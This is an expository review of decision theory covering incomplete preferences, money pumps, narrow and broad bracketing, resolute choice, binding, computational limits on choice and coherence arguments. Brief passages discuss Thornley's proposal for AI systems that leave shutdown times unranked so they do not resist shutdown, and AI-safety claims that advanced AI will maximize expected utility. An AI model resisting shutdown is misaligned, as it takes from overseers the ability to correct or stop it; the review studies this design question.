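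The critic has a point when the agent faces a single series of choices that she knows in advance. She reaches one outcome, and someone with complete preferences who ranked that outcome highest could have made the same choices. Petersen replies that the rule has not changed what she was free to choose at the start. Offered the egg, the egg plus $1 or the album, she will take one of the last two. Offered the egg plus $1, the album or the album plus $1, she might still take the egg plus $1, because she does not rank it against the album plus $1. An observer who had concluded from the first choice that she finds the egg plus $1 and the album equally good would wrongly predict that she is certain to take the album plus $1.

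Offers she did not foresee can reveal the difference within a single history. Suppose she has turned down the egg and has the album. She swaps the album for the egg plus $1, then swaps back. Later she swaps it for the egg plus $2 and swaps back again. The rule allows all four swaps because she never takes anything worse than an option she has turned down. If her preferences were complete and she made each swap willingly, she would have to find the album exactly as good as the egg plus $1 and exactly as good as the egg plus $2. That is impossible, since she prefers the egg plus $2 to the egg plus $1.

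After these swaps, though, she can no longer accept the egg plus $1, because she has turned down the egg plus $2. She must keep the album, even though she does not prefer it to the egg plus $1. Each better egg she turns down adds to the eggs she must refuse later, so the rule does fill some of the gaps in her preferences as she goes.

Petersen accepts that this happens when new options appear unexpectedly, and proves a limit on it. Suppose a person's options fall into separate classes, such as eggs with various sums of money and albums with various sums. She can rank any two options in the same class but no two from different classes. However many choices she faces, at least one option from each class will remain among those she can choose freely.

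This limit does not cover many ordinary gaps. Suppose she cannot rank the album against the egg, but prefers the egg plus a million dollars to either one alone. Because she can compare the egg plus a million with both, her options do not form separate classes, and the theorem does not apply.

Filling gaps in this way does the woman little harm, since it only stops her from taking something worse than she could have had. It matters more to someone who wants the gaps to last. Petersen wrote the article in response to Thornley's proposal for AI systems that would not resist being shut down, because they leave outcomes with different shutdown times unranked. The critic cares about what such a system would actually do, and is not much reassured that it was free to choose otherwise at the start. Petersen replies that Thornley's proposal places further requirements on the system's choices. However,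 Petersen had not yet worked out how a system would behave if it followed both those requirements and the rule.

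## Combining decisions, planning and keeping to plans

The simplest remedy for narrow bracketing is to evaluate decisions together. Read and colleagues concluded that people who do this generally end up better off, and that many fail to do it when they could. But to compare totals, a person has to know which other decisions she will face, what each will offer, whether one event will settle several of them, and how much she likes each total. In the 1981 problem, people had all of this on a single sheet except their own preferences, and they still did much better when someone else had worked out the totals.

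Outside the laboratory, people often have to guess which decisions are coming, and a wrong guess can leave them worse off than if they had ignored the other decisions. For example, a loss-averse chooser may value one of Samuelson's bets (win $200 or lose $100) at −25 and two together at +25. If she accepts the first because she expects a second, and the second is never offered, she is left with a single bet she didn't want. If the chance of a second offer is q, accepting the first is worth 25q − 25(1 − q), so she should accept only if q is above 50%.

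### When narrow goals work better

Combining decisions can also backfire for someone who knows exactly what is coming, because she may later not want to carry out her plan. *Motivational Goal Bracketing with Non-rational Goals* (Koch and Nafziger, 2021) models a person who plans sensibly but gives too much weight to the present when she has to act.

For example, a student has two exams, and passing each is worth 100 to her. If she studies for an exam, she has an 80% chance of passing it, and if she doesn't, she will fail. The effort of studying for each exam is as bad for her as losing 44. A week ahead, studying looks worthwhile because its expected benefit is 80. When the day to study comes, she gives everything in the future half its weight, so the 80 counts as only 40 and she doesn't study.

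She can change this by setting a goal for each exam. In the model, she measures each result against the goal, and here each unit of shortfall counts double. With a goal of 10, a pass feels like 90 and a fail like −20, so the result of studying feels like 68 on average. On the day, studying is worth half of 68, minus 44, which is −10. Not studying is worth half of −20, which is also −10, so the goal is just high enough to make her study. The goal makes every result feel worse, but a week ahead she still values each exam at 24 with it (68 minus 44) and at 0 without it.

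If she sets one goal for both exams combined, a single pass can be enough to meet it. This protects her against bad luck, but also when she studies for only one exam, which Koch and Nafziger call the "leaning-back effect". The combined goal has to be 50 for her to study for both. With that goal, she values the two exams at 20 in total a week ahead, compared with 48 under two separate goals.

Narrow goals are better in this model if p² is at least µ(1 − p)², where p is the chance that effort succeeds and µ is the weight on a shortfall. When shortfalls count double, p must be at least about 59%. Below that, protection against bad luck matters more, and a combined goal is better if any goal is worth setting. But a combined goal is never best if the student learns her first result before she has to study for the second exam. She would stop working after a pass, and have less reason to study for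 the first exam because she could make up for a fail later.

In *Goals and bracketing under mental accounting* (2016), Koch and Nafziger use a related model to explain why people set some goals narrowly and others broadly. A lecturer should set daily goals for preparing classes, since an hour's work reliably produces slides, but should judge research over a longer period, since a good day's work on a proof may lead nowhere. A dieter should count calories every day but weigh herself less often, because weight fluctuates for reasons she can't control. They also show that a daily income target can be the best choice for a taxi driver who overvalues the present. Some of the earnings she loses may therefore be what she gives up to motivate herself to work.

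Some field evidence suggests that narrower goals help. *A Field Experiment on Subgoal Framing to Boost Volunteering* (Rai, Sharif and colleagues, 2022) studied 9,108 volunteers at an American crisis-counseling service who had all promised to work 200 hours in a year. Fewer than 5% of those who had been there at least a year had kept that promise. When the researchers presented the same promise as 4 hours every week or 8 hours every two weeks, volunteers worked 8% more over 12 weeks.

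The benefit lasted longer with the two-week goal, perhaps because a volunteer who missed one week could make up for it in the next. The experiment is stronger evidence that narrow goals help than it is for Koch and Nafziger's explanation of why, because smaller goals may also help by bringing deadlines closer or making the work seem more manageable.

### A standing rule for small risks

In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, Kahneman and Lovallo (1993) attribute excessive caution to a habit of treating each problem as unique. People consider the current choice separately from later opportunities, so they don't see how far the risks offset one another. A standing policy, such as never buying an extended warranty on a household appliance, avoids this without requiring a forecast of every later decision.

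Suppose each warranty costs $60 and covers a 5% chance of a $400 repair. Refusing one saves $40 on average. Over 30 appliances, she saves $1,200 on average and loses money overall only if at least five need repairs, which has about a 1.6% chance. The policy is less reassuring if she will buy only two appliances in her life, because she then saves $80 on average and has almost a 10% chance of losing money overall.

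The risks also have to be fairly independent. If all 30 appliances shared a part that would fail either in all of them or in none, refusing the warranties would be one large gamble, with a 5% chance of a $12,000 repair bill.

Finally, the policy must not expose her to ruin. Someone with only $300 who keeps accepting Samuelson's bets has about a 24% chance of eventually losing all of it, even though every bet is favorable. With $1,000, the chance is below 1%. The danger is much greater if she raises her stakes as she gets richer. If she repeatedly bets everything she has on an even chance of tripling it, her expected wealth after ten rounds is about 58 times what she started with, but the chance that she has nothing left is 1,023 in 1,024. She can therefore sensibly apply the policy to the risk of a broken refrigerator, but not to the risk of a house fire.

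### One plan for two bets

A policy does no good if she abandons it whenever a particular risk looks unpleasant. The same difficulty can arise with only two decisions. Suppose the loss-averse person knows that she will receive two of Samuelson's bets, a day apart, and will learn both results at the end. Today she would rather have two bets than none, and none rather than one. But she judges each bet afresh when it arrives, so tomorrow the second will look like a bad bet. What she ends up with depends on how she plans:

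| Type of chooser | First bet | Second bet | Value to her at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Accepts | Refuses | −25 |
| Sophisticated | Refuses | Refuses | 0 |
| Resolute | Accepts | Accepts | +25 |

A naive chooser plans to accept both bets and doesn't foresee that she will change her mind. A sophisticated chooser predicts that she will refuse the second bet, so she sees that accepting the first would leave her with a single bet. A resolute chooser adopts the best plan and carries it out.

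Planning without foresight gives the worst result here. The naive chooser ends up with an outcome that she likes less, both today and tomorrow, than refusing every bet. If she had judged the first bet alone, she would have refused it and been better off.

### Whether a plan gives a reason

The philosopher Edward McClennen is the best-known defender of resolute choice. The main argument for it is that a sophisticated chooser may pay for something that a resolute chooser gets for free (Thoma 2019, *Risk Aversion and the Long Run*). In the two-bet example, a sophisticated chooser would pay up to about $18 today for a contract that forced her to accept both bets. She would then have the same bets as a resolute chooser but less money in every outcome, so her total is dominated.

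Thoma points out that the agent could also avoid this loss by refusing both the contract and the bets. The argument therefore counts against always being sophisticated but does not prove that the agent must always be resolute.

David Gauthier, another philosopher, defended keeping to plans by comparing whole courses of action. On one version of his test, a person should carry on with a plan as long as she can expect to do better by carrying on than if she had never adopted it. By this test she should accept the second bet, because she values two bets at +25 and would otherwise have had nothing. But if she learns that she has lost the first bet, carrying on will leave her either $200 down or $100 up. She likes that less than never having started, so the test no longer supports continuing.

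Critics object that a plan gives Sally no reason to follow it once she prefers to do something else. When she is offered the second bet, she wants to refuse it, and nothing forces her to accept. Having planned to accept doesn't change what the bet will pay. Elga raised a similar objection to rules that require her to take account of bets she has already refused.

The objection is less convincing in this example than it might be elsewhere, because she wants to refuse the second bet only when she judges it alone. If she considered it together with the first, whose result she doesn't yet know, she would want to accept it. Thoma replies more generally that a person's goals concern outcomes, not the gambles that lead to them, so acting against a preference between two gambles can still be a sensible way to pursue those goals.

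Michael Bratman, a philosopher who studies intentions, takes a more limited position. He thinks that if a person would regret having given in once the plan is over, she has a reason to keep going even though she would now rather stop. This gives a dieter a reason to refuse cake if she would be sorry tomorrow that she ate it. It gives a bettor a reason to take the second bet only if she will eventually judge the two bets together, since someone who always judges them separately will never regret refusing.

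Wlodek Rabinowicz proposes an intermediate approach, "wise choice". A wise chooser, like a sophisticated one, predicts her later choices, but she recognizes that adopting a plan may change what she will want later. If she expects the plan to have this effect, she can accept both bets. If not, she should refuse both.

She may be unsure which is true of her. Wilkinson, in *Can risk aversion survive the long run?*, calls deciding under this uncertainty "self-predictive choice". The calculation is the same as when she was unsure whether a second offer would come, so she should accept the first bet only if she is more than 50% likely to accept the second.

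Plans seem to influence people even when nothing enforces them. In an online experiment by Kaiser, Koch and Nafziger, people worked more if they had set a goal a few days before a task than if they set one at the start. This happened even though they revised their original goals.

### A lifetime of small risks

Thoma uses resolute choice to question whether it makes sense to be cautious about small risks at all. Her main target is a theory by the philosopher Lara Buchak, in which a person can dislike risk even if every dollar is worth the same to her. The calculation starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by a weight that depends on the chance of getting it. In Buchak's usual example, the weight is the square of the chance. The worst outcome of Samuelson's bet is a loss of $100, and there is an even chance of getting $300 more than that, so the bet is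 worth

−100 + (½)² × 300 = −25.

Two bets together are worth −$12.50, so this person, unlike the loss-averse chooser, still refuses them. Three are worth about $9, and a hundred are worth more than $4,000.

Once the earlier bets have paid out, though, one more bet is worth −$25 to her, however much she has won. So if she is sophisticated and knows the series will end after a hundred bets, she refuses them all, by the same backward reasoning Samuelson used against his colleague. If she is resolute, she accepts all hundred. Thoma adds that a sophisticated person might also accept the bets if she never knew which would be the last, because she would have no fixed end to reason backward from.

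Most people take similar risks repeatedly, even if they never receive a hundred identical bets. One of Thoma's examples is a commuter who can cycle to work, which always takes the same time, or take a train that may be early or late. Suppose an early train is as good for her as winning Samuelson's bet, and a late one is as bad as losing it. If she is resolute, she will cycle on both mornings when she plans two at a time, but take the train on all three when she plans three at a time.

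Thoma then appeals to the common view that a person may ignore part of her situation only if she has good reason to think that including it would not change her choice. For a resolute person with Buchak's preferences, any of the other risky choices in her life could change what she chooses now. As the number of bets grows, the value of each approaches its average payoff, so she should treat small risks almost as a risk-neutral person would. Buchak's theory then no longer justifies Samuelson's colleague in refusing a single bet, although it seemed well suited to cases like his.

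The theory could avoid this conclusion by letting people choose their own brackets or by not requiring them to be resolute. Thoma thinks either change would make the theory much less useful. Someone with a given attitude to risk could then accept every bet, refuse every bet or accept only some, so knowing that attitude would do little to help them decide what to do or help others predict their choices.

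Wilkinson replies that risk aversion still matters in many decisions. When two options have the same average, a risk-averse person can keep preferring the safer one however often she faces the choice. Someone with CARA preferences may also refuse the riskier option every time. More importantly, a person may not face enough decisions in her life for the effect to occur. This is likely when the stakes are very high, or when she is extremely risk-averse or near the end of her life.

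The effect can require thousands of choices. In one of Wilkinson's examples, a donor can either cure one person of blindness for certain or take a 1% chance of curing 101 people. If she values results at the square root of the number cured, she prefers the safe option unless she will face the choice more than 2,540 times.

Wilkinson says that 11 repetitions are enough for someone who follows Buchak's theory and squares the chances, but this appears to be a mistake. Eleven gambles have only a 10.5% chance of curing anyone. Squaring that gives about 1.1%, so the 11 gambles are worth little more than one cure, compared with 11 cures for certain. The number of repetitions needed is actually more than 300,000, which makes Wilkinson's point stronger.

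Other risks can have a similar effect even if a choice is never repeated. Wilkinson proves, under some conditions, that if enough independent gambles follow a decision, Buchak's theory ranks the option with the higher average first. But for any given number of later gambles, some decisions have stakes too high for this to happen. Thoma's argument is therefore strong for decisions about commuting and appliance warranties, but much weaker for decisions about choosing a career or starting a war.

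### When only binding helps

Resolute choice assumes that a person can make a plan and then simply follow it. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, describe a case in which they think a person needs something stronger. Satan has cut an apple into infinitely many slices. He offers them to Eve one at a time, faster and faster, so that she has decided about all of them within an hour. She can take any finite number without penalty, but if she takes infinitely many, she must leave the Garden of Eden. Above all she wants to stay, and after that to eat as much apple as possible.

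Each slice is worth taking whatever she does about the others. If she takes only finitely many others, one more gives her extra apple and she can still stay in the Garden. If she takes infinitely many others, she will have to leave anyway and may as well have the slice. But if she follows this reasoning every time, she takes them all and has to leave, which is worse for her than taking none.

Broad bracketing doesn't solve Eve's problem. She can think about the total each time and still correctly find that one more slice improves it, because with infinitely many slices, no single one causes the penalty. This could not happen with a finite number of slices. If the penalty began at the thousandth slice, for example, she would see that the thousandth was not worth taking and could stop at 999.

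If Eve could choose all her slices at once, she should take some large finite number, although no number would be best because she could always take one more. When she has to decide slice by slice, it matters whether she can control her later choices. If she can bind herself to stop after a million slices, she should do so. If she only plans to stop there, the next slice will also be worth taking and nothing will prevent her from taking it.

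Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that if Eve is sure her present choice won't influence her later ones, rationality requires her to take every slice. To make this easier to accept, they replace her with infinitely many advisers in separate cubicles, each of whom decides about one slice. An adviser can't affect what the others do, so each does best for Eve by taking the slice.

The binding also has to be extremely reliable. If Eve had even one chance in ten million of giving in at each later slice, independently of the others, she would be virtually certain to take infinitely many slices.

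Arntzenius and colleagues say that Eve loses the Garden because she can't bind herself, not because she is irrational. Someone who believes in resolute choice would disagree, since on that view Eve's plan to stop after a million slices would be reason enough for her to stop. Meacham also rejects their defense in *Binding and Its Consequences* (2010). He argues that never counting a disaster against a decision rule when binding would have prevented it has surprising consequences for other debates in decision theory.

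Bartha, Barker and Hájek (2014), in *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg*, compare people in Eve's position to people with cyclic preferences. Both are vulnerable to a money pump, but Eve's preferences have no obvious defect that she could correct.

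## Whether limits on computation justify narrow bracketing

Someone with thirty yes-or-no decisions has 2³⁰ possible combinations, more than a billion. If she could evaluate a million of them a second, she would finish in about 18 minutes. With sixty decisions, she would need more than 36,000 years. If she made the sixty decisions separately, she would have only 120 options to evaluate.

The most serious defense of narrow bracketing is that a person who can't compare all the totals has to simplify somehow, and taking one decision at a time may be as good a way as any. But a large number of combinations doesn't by itself prove that the best one is too hard to find, because there may be a shortcut to it. For example, the shopper who chose her lamp and her boots separately found the best of four combinations without comparing them.

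### Problems with no known shortcut

Computer scientists call a problem *tractable* if some method solves it in a time that grows no faster than a polynomial, such as n² or n³, where n is the length of the problem's description. Checking every combination fails this test, since each extra yes-or-no decision doubles the work but adds only a line or so to the description. The test is lenient, since a method that takes n¹⁰⁰ steps passes even though nobody could use it.

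For many problems, checking an answer is easy but nobody knows a fast way to find one. Anyone can confirm that a school timetable has no clashes, for example, but drawing one up may take a lot of trial and error. The class *NP* contains the problems for which a computer can check a proposed answer in polynomial time. A problem is *NP-hard* if a polynomial-time method for solving it would provide one for every problem in NP.

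Most researchers believe that no such method exists, a conjecture written as P ≠ NP. It was still unsolved on November 28, 2026, according to *AI's assault on the impossible* (Basu and Sabin, 2026). *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet* (Maier, 2026) describes a public attempt to settle it with many AI agents.

### What a tractable chooser can maximize

Camara (2021), in *Computationally Tractable Choice*, uses this conjecture to study a person who faces many decisions at once. Each decision offers a short list of gambles, she can combine her choices freely, and one event may settle several gambles. Camara assumes that her choices maximize the expected value of some continuous utility function and that a computer could reproduce them in polynomial time. His first theorem also assumes symmetry, meaning that she doesn't care which decision a payoff comes from. If P ≠ NP, her utility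 function must then be a sum of separate parts:

u(x₁, …, xₙ) = f(x₁) + … + f(xₙ).

With such a function, the best choice in one decision never depends on the others, so she chooses exactly as a narrow bracketer would. For every other symmetric utility function, finding the best combination is NP-hard.

The proof turns a problem known to be hard into a set of gambles. Suppose a host is deciding whether to serve curry and whether to serve chili. Ann and Ben each want at least one of the two dishes, and Cara wants at least one of them left off the menu. Serving exactly one dish pleases everybody. This is easy to work out with two dishes, but with hundreds of dishes and guests, where each guest is pleased if either of two conditions holds, finding the menu that pleases the most guests is NP-hard.

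In Camara's simplest case, the chooser can eat only one piece of fruit before the rest spoils, and she likes all fruit equally. To turn the host's puzzle into gambles for her, put the guests' names in a hat and draw one:

| Dish | "Serve it" gamble | "Leave it off" gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Curry | A pear if the name is Ann or Ben | A pear if the name is Cara |
| Chili | An apple if the name is Ann or Ben | An apple if the name is Cara |

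Each gamble wins if that decision about the dish would please the guest whose name comes up, so her chance of having fruit equals the share of guests that the corresponding menu would please. A narrow bracketer takes the "serve it" gamble both times because it wins two times in three, so she gets no fruit if Cara's name comes up. Taking one gamble of each kind would guarantee her a piece of fruit.

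Writing out these gambles takes little time, however many dishes and guests there are. A tractable method for choosing the best gambles would therefore also solve the host's puzzle and, through it, every problem in NP.

Camara proves that a similar translation works for every symmetric utility function that isn't a sum of separate parts, though some need an adjustment. For example, if the chooser values money at the square of her total, a guest who is pleased for two reasons would count four times as much as a guest who is pleased for one. To make both kinds of guest count the same, Camara splits each guest's draw into three equally likely cases, with prizes of 1 in two of them and about 0.82 in the third.

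### Why caring about total income implies risk neutrality

If a person cares only about her total income, her utility function has the form f(x₁ + … + xₙ). This is a sum of separate functions, one for each income source, only if an extra dollar from one source adds the same utility whatever the other sources pay, so f must be linear. If P ≠ NP, she can therefore maximize expected utility tractably only if she is risk neutral.

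Rabin and Weizsäcker's result also allowed constant absolute risk aversion (CARA), but only for independent gambles. Camara's proof relies on correlated gambles, like those in the host's puzzle, where a single draw from the hat decides everything.

The theorem therefore doesn't show that finding the best total is hard when all the gambles are independent. Each gamble in Rabin and Weizsäcker's experiments had its own draw, so the theorem is of limited use in defending the people who chose dominated totals there.

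The theorem also uses a weak definition of rationality. A chooser's decisions must maximize some utility function, but that function need not describe what she wants. The square-root chooser who took a sure $26 and then flipped a coin for $300 or $400 was maximizing √x₁ + √x₂, so she counts as both rational and tractable, even though she could have had $21 more in every case. The theorem may explain why a consistent person with limited time would choose as she did, but it doesn't show that her choices served her well.

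### Deciding in the right order

When decisions concern different kinds of things, a person can take some of the connections between them into account with little computation. In one of Camara's examples, a consumer decides where to live and whether to buy sunscreen and a winter coat. Neither product directly affects the other's value, but the value of each depends on the climate. If she can't get sunscreen, she may choose a colder city and then need the coat.

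She can deal with this by working out what she would buy in each city, one product at a time, and then comparing the cities. With ten cities and twenty products, she evaluates 400 options and then compares ten plans. Checking every combination would mean evaluating more than ten million.

Camara calls this method *dynamic choice bracketing*. His second and third theorems drop the symmetry assumption and show roughly when the method works. They can be pictured with a graph that has a dot for each decision and a line between any two decisions that affect each other's value. One then deletes dots, or merges dots that share a line, until every remaining dot has a line to every other. If the largest number of dots that can remain grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of decisions, dynamic bracketing finds the best combination in polynomial time. If it grows faster, no tractable method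 does. In the example of the cities, at most two dots can remain, however many products there are.

Ordinary brackets are also tractable if they are small enough. A shopper with 1,000 yes-or-no decisions could sort them into 100 brackets of ten and try every combination within each, for a total of 102,400 combinations. She could put things that go together, such as cereal and milk, in the same bracket.

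Neither method solves the problem of risk to a person's total income. Unless she is risk neutral, the value of each source of income depends on all the others, so the sources can't be divided into groups and evaluated separately.

The negative part of this result relies on the *non-uniform exponential time hypothesis*, a stronger conjecture than P ≠ NP. Camara's fourth theorem relies on a conjecture whose strength is between those two. Both conjectures are unproved, since each implies P ≠ NP, which is still an open question. Either could be false even if P ≠ NP is true.

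### Good totals without consistent choices

Someone who can't find the best total might settle for one that is reasonably close. According to Camara's fourth theorem, for many goals she can't guarantee even this if her choices are tractable and obey the axioms of expected utility. The more decisions she faces, the smaller the share of the best available value she gets on some menus.

An example based on his proof shows how this happens. A bag holds 100 numbered balls, and someone will draw one. A woman makes 98 decisions, numbered 1 to 98, and in each she can bet either on the ball with the same number or on balls 99 and 100 together. Every winning bet pays $1, and she values her total winnings at their square root.

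If she brackets narrowly, she always bets on balls 99 and 100, which doubles her chance of winning each bet. This gives her a 2% chance of $98, with an expected utility of 0.02 × √98, or about 0.20. If she instead bet on a different ball each time, she would have a 98% chance of $1, with an expected utility of 0.98. Narrow bracketing therefore gives her about a fifth of the expected utility she could have had. With 9,998 decisions and 10,000 balls, it would give her about a fiftieth.

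Her total isn't dominated, because she wins $1.96 on average by bracketing narrowly and would win only $0.98 on average with the other plan. It is bad only because she dislikes risk.

She can do much better by keeping a record of the bets she has already made. At each decision, she picks the bet that adds most to the value of her total so far and ignores later decisions. Her first bet is on balls 99 and 100, which is worth 0.02. A second bet on the same balls would raise the value to only 0.028, while a bet on ball 2 raises it to 0.03, so she spreads her bets from then on. She ends up with 0.99, the highest value possible.

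Camara proves that this *greedy* method always achieves at least half the best value if having more is never worse and each addition is worth less the more one already has. The method violates the axioms of expected utility because it gives earlier decisions absolute priority over later ones. He calls the result a *choice trilemma* because, for many goals, a person's choices cannot be tractable, consistent with the axioms and reliably close to the best all at once. He concludes that economists should reconsider how they define rationality.

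A guarantee of half the value is weak, though, because on a square-root scale $25 has half the value of $100. The greedy method can also produce a dominated total. If the square-root chooser takes the sure $26 first and counts it in her second decision, she still prefers the flip for $300 or $400 to a sure $347. Her total is the same dominated one as before, although it has about 97% of the best value on her scale. If the decisions come in the opposite order, she accepts both flips under the greedy method, which is her best combination.

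### Costly attention and partial information

Other economists explain narrow bracketing by what people notice rather than what they can compute. In *Choice Simplification*, Kőszegi and Matějka (2020) suppose that it takes effort for people to think about what they want. In their simplest example, a consumer deciding how much of two goods to buy can first learn only one thing: her current taste for one of the goods, the difference between her two tastes, or their sum.

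If the goods are substitutes, such as a restaurant dinner and a play, she gains most from learning the difference, because it tells her which to favor. She then spends the same total every time and varies only how she divides it, as if she had a fixed entertainment budget. If the goods are complements, she learns the sum instead, so she varies how much she buys but always buys the two in equal amounts.

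In that model, both choices rest on the same limited information. Lian's *A Theory of Narrow Thinking* (2020) instead assumes that a person has different things in mind at different moments. When she buys food, she knows the price of food but has only a vague idea of the price of gasoline, and when she buys gasoline, the reverse is true. Lian treats her as a team whose members want the same thing but don't share everything they know. If food becomes more expensive, she would do best to cut back a little on everything. But she isn't thinking about food prices when she fills her tank, so most of the adjustment falls on food.

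In both accounts, narrow choices can be the best response to a real limit, since a person who reviewed her whole budget before every purchase might lose more in time and effort than she gained. Lian's account also implies that people will bracket less narrowly when they make their decisions together, in the same state of mind. The laboratory evidence for this is poor, as Rabin and Weizsäcker, and Ellis and Freeman, found that putting two decisions side by side made little difference to how narrowly people bracketed.

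### When combining is easy

None of these limits can explain why the workers ignored the decoding they already had to do. Fallucchi and Kaufmann argue that this result contradicts the accounts of Lian and of Kőszegi and Matějka, because the workers had all the information in front of them and needed only two small sums to combine it.

A defender could reply that people don't weigh the effort each time. They may follow a habit of making decisions separately, which works well on the whole, even when combining them would be easy. *Decision-Making when Computational Complexity Drives Uncertainty* (Bossaerts, 2026) gives some support to the first part of this reply. It reviews two decades of research on hard problems and reports that people don't seem to set their level of effort in advance.

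But a better habit would take very little more computation. Camara, in *Tractable Choice*, imagines a method that solves 99% of problems in a minute and takes a year over the rest. A person could run it for a minute and, if it hasn't finished, settle for a worse answer. He offers this example to critics who say that complexity theory gives too much weight to worst cases. He thinks they are actually objecting to the standard definition of rationality, which requires the best choice every time.

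The same idea applied to bracketing would be to combine decisions when that is easy and take them separately when it isn't. Someone who did this would compare the four totals in the 1981 problem and never choose A with D. Tractability doesn't rule this out, because it limits how well one method can do across all possible menus, and she could memorize the best answer for any particular menu. The limits on computation therefore justify some narrow bracketing when many decisions interact, but not the mistakes people make with two decisions in the laboratory.

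### What more computing power would change

An agent that chooses by checking every combination gains little from extra speed. Each doubling of its speed lets it handle one more yes-or-no decision in the same time. If it can check a billion combinations, it can consider about 30 decisions together, and a millionfold increase in speed raises that to about 50. More computing power allows wider brackets, but some problems will always be too large. Camara points out that a problem that is intractable in this sense is intractable for both a child and an expert with a supercomputer.

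A very capable agent might gain much more than these figures suggest. Camara's proofs concern worst cases, using gambles designed to be as hard as the hardest puzzles. Real decisions may have a structure that the agent can exploit, as with the cities and the sunscreen. The theorems also describe how the work grows, so they don't establish how many decisions a given agent can combine before it has to simplify. With a few dozen decisions, a fast enough agent could check every combination of choices, so computational limits wouldn't justify narrow bracketing.

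A proof that P = NP would remove the barrier in principle, because an agent could then find the best combination in polynomial time for any utility function it could compute quickly. The method might still be too slow to use, for example if it took n¹⁰⁰ steps.

Even if the barrier remains, an agent that lacks computing power can avoid dominated totals of money by making every decision separately as if it were risk neutral, even when the gambles are correlated.

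Choosing as if it were risk neutral would, however, make a risk-averse agent bear risks it dislikes. With the 100 balls, it would be left with a 2% chance of $98. The greedy method would serve its goal far better there, but doesn't rule out dominated totals. An agent with too many decisions to combine may therefore have to choose between ruling out dominated totals and staying close to what it wants.

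## What a dominated total shows about rationality

The premise of a *coherence argument* is that anyone who breaks a certain rule of choice will, in some situation, end up with a dominated total, and the conclusion is that a rational person follows the rule. De Finetti's Dutch book argument and the case for complete preferences in *Money-Pump Arguments* both have this form.

A dominated total counts against a person only if several things are true:

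- A better total was available to her. No official could have moved money from factory emission controls to screening newborns, so the gap between them doesn't show that any official was irrational.
- She knew enough to find it. If she didn't know which offers were coming, Thornley points out, her loss may be due to ignorance and not to any defect in her preferences.
- The same person made all the choices, with the same aims throughout.
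- The total is worse by a standard that she accepts.

According to Thornley, philosophers usually draw conclusions about what rationality requires, while writers on AI safety predict how advanced AI systems will behave. The prediction depends on the further premise that these systems will not choose dominated totals.

### A hospital budget

Many coherence arguments involve a trader who profits from someone's inconsistency. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, gives one without a trader in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). His example comes from an experiment published in 2000, in which participants read about Robert, a hospital administrator. Robert could spend $1 million on a liver transplant for a five-year-old boy or on other hospital needs. Most participants were angry with Robert for even considering the choice.

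Yudkowsky gives Robert a budget of $100 million and a long list of options, including these:

| Option | Cost | Lives saved | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training nurses to insert central lines hygienically | $10,000 | 100 | $100 |
| A dialysis machine | $100,000 | 3 | $33,333 |
| The liver transplant | $1,000,000 | 1 | $1,000,000 |

Suppose Robert cares only about how many lives he saves. If he funds one option and turns down another that costs less per life, he could save more people by moving the money. So if he is saving as many as possible, nothing he funds costs more per life than anything he refuses, and all his choices are consistent with a single price per life somewhere between the two groups. For example, if he funds everything below $500,000 per life, refuses everything above $600,000 and has no options in between, his choices fit a value of $510,000 per life as well as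 they fit $590,000. The equal-benefit rule for dividing a budget between agencies works in much the same way.

Robert doesn't need to have a price in mind. He might refuse on principle to think of one and just rearrange his spending until he can't save any more people. The price also doesn't measure how much he values a life. With a larger budget, he would fund more expensive options, so the price would rise even though his aims had not changed.

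The argument also assumes that Robert can move money in small amounts. Yudkowsky acknowledges that the neat result fails when options are large, but says that Robert will still buy the best options he can afford, which isn't always true. In the earlier example of three all-or-nothing projects and a $10 million budget, he would save the most lives by refusing the project that costs least per life, so no single price per life fits his choice.

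If Robert values some lives more than others, counting lives no longer reveals his mistakes, but inconsistent trade-offs still can. Yudkowsky illustrates this with fruit. Alice starts with 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades the 8 apples for 2 oranges, then trades one orange for 2 apples and another for 3 apples. She ends up with 5 apples and 1 orange, because she gave 4 apples for each orange and then traded two oranges away for fewer apples each. If she wants apples, she would have done better not to trade, whatever an orange is worth to her. Yudkowsky claims that, in general, if no set of relative values fits a person's trades, that person could have had more of something without having less of anything else.

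Whether Robert passes this test depends on which decisions an observer counts together. Suppose he saves four older patients instead of one child one year, and one child instead of five older patients the next. Each choice is easy to defend and neither is dominated on its own, so an observer who judges each year separately will find nothing wrong. But over the two years he saves one child and four older patients, when the opposite choices would have saved one child and five older patients.

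### Why the total has to be dominated

A coherence argument is meant to apply to people regardless of what they want, so it needs an outcome that is a loss for all of them. A merely suboptimal total isn't enough, because someone with consistent preferences would choose it. For example, a person with strong enough constant absolute risk aversion (CARA) would refuse Samuelson's favorable bet a hundred times.

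For the same reason, a person can avoid dominated totals and still choose badly. Suppose a CARA chooser with r = 0.1 can take a sure $7 or flip a coin for $0 or $100. She values the flip at $6.93, so she takes the $7. If she faces this choice fifty separate times, she collects $350. Fifty independent flips would have paid $2,500 on average, with about one chance in 54 billion of paying less than $350. Her total is not dominated, because the flips could have paid less. Deciding separately doesn't make her worse off by her own standards, since she would also refuse all fifty flips as a package. Most people would think her choices absurd, but no coherence argument can show that they are irrational.

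### Whether there are coherence theorems

Yudkowsky draws a much broader conclusion than the one about hospital budgets. He thinks that anyone who avoids dominated totals must act as if she were maximizing expected utility. He admits in a footnote that his examples are only intuitive arguments that such a theorem ought to exist, and he refers readers to the professional literature for the actual theorems.

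In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley replies that the literature contains no theorem of this kind. The results that people usually cite each leave something out:

| Result | What it establishes | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem | Preferences fit expected utility if and only if they satisfy four axioms, one of which is completeness | Any link to dominated totals |
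| Dutch book arguments | Beliefs that break the rules of probability can lead to a sure loss | Any restriction on preferences |
| Complete class theorem | A policy avoids dominance if and only if it maximizes expected utility for some set of probabilities | A reason to have complete and transitive preferences, which the theorem assumes |

The gap matters because people with incomplete preferences can avoid dominated totals by remembering what they have turned down. Thornley adds that Gustafsson's money pumps for the other three axioms assume completeness, so they don't show that such people must satisfy those axioms either.

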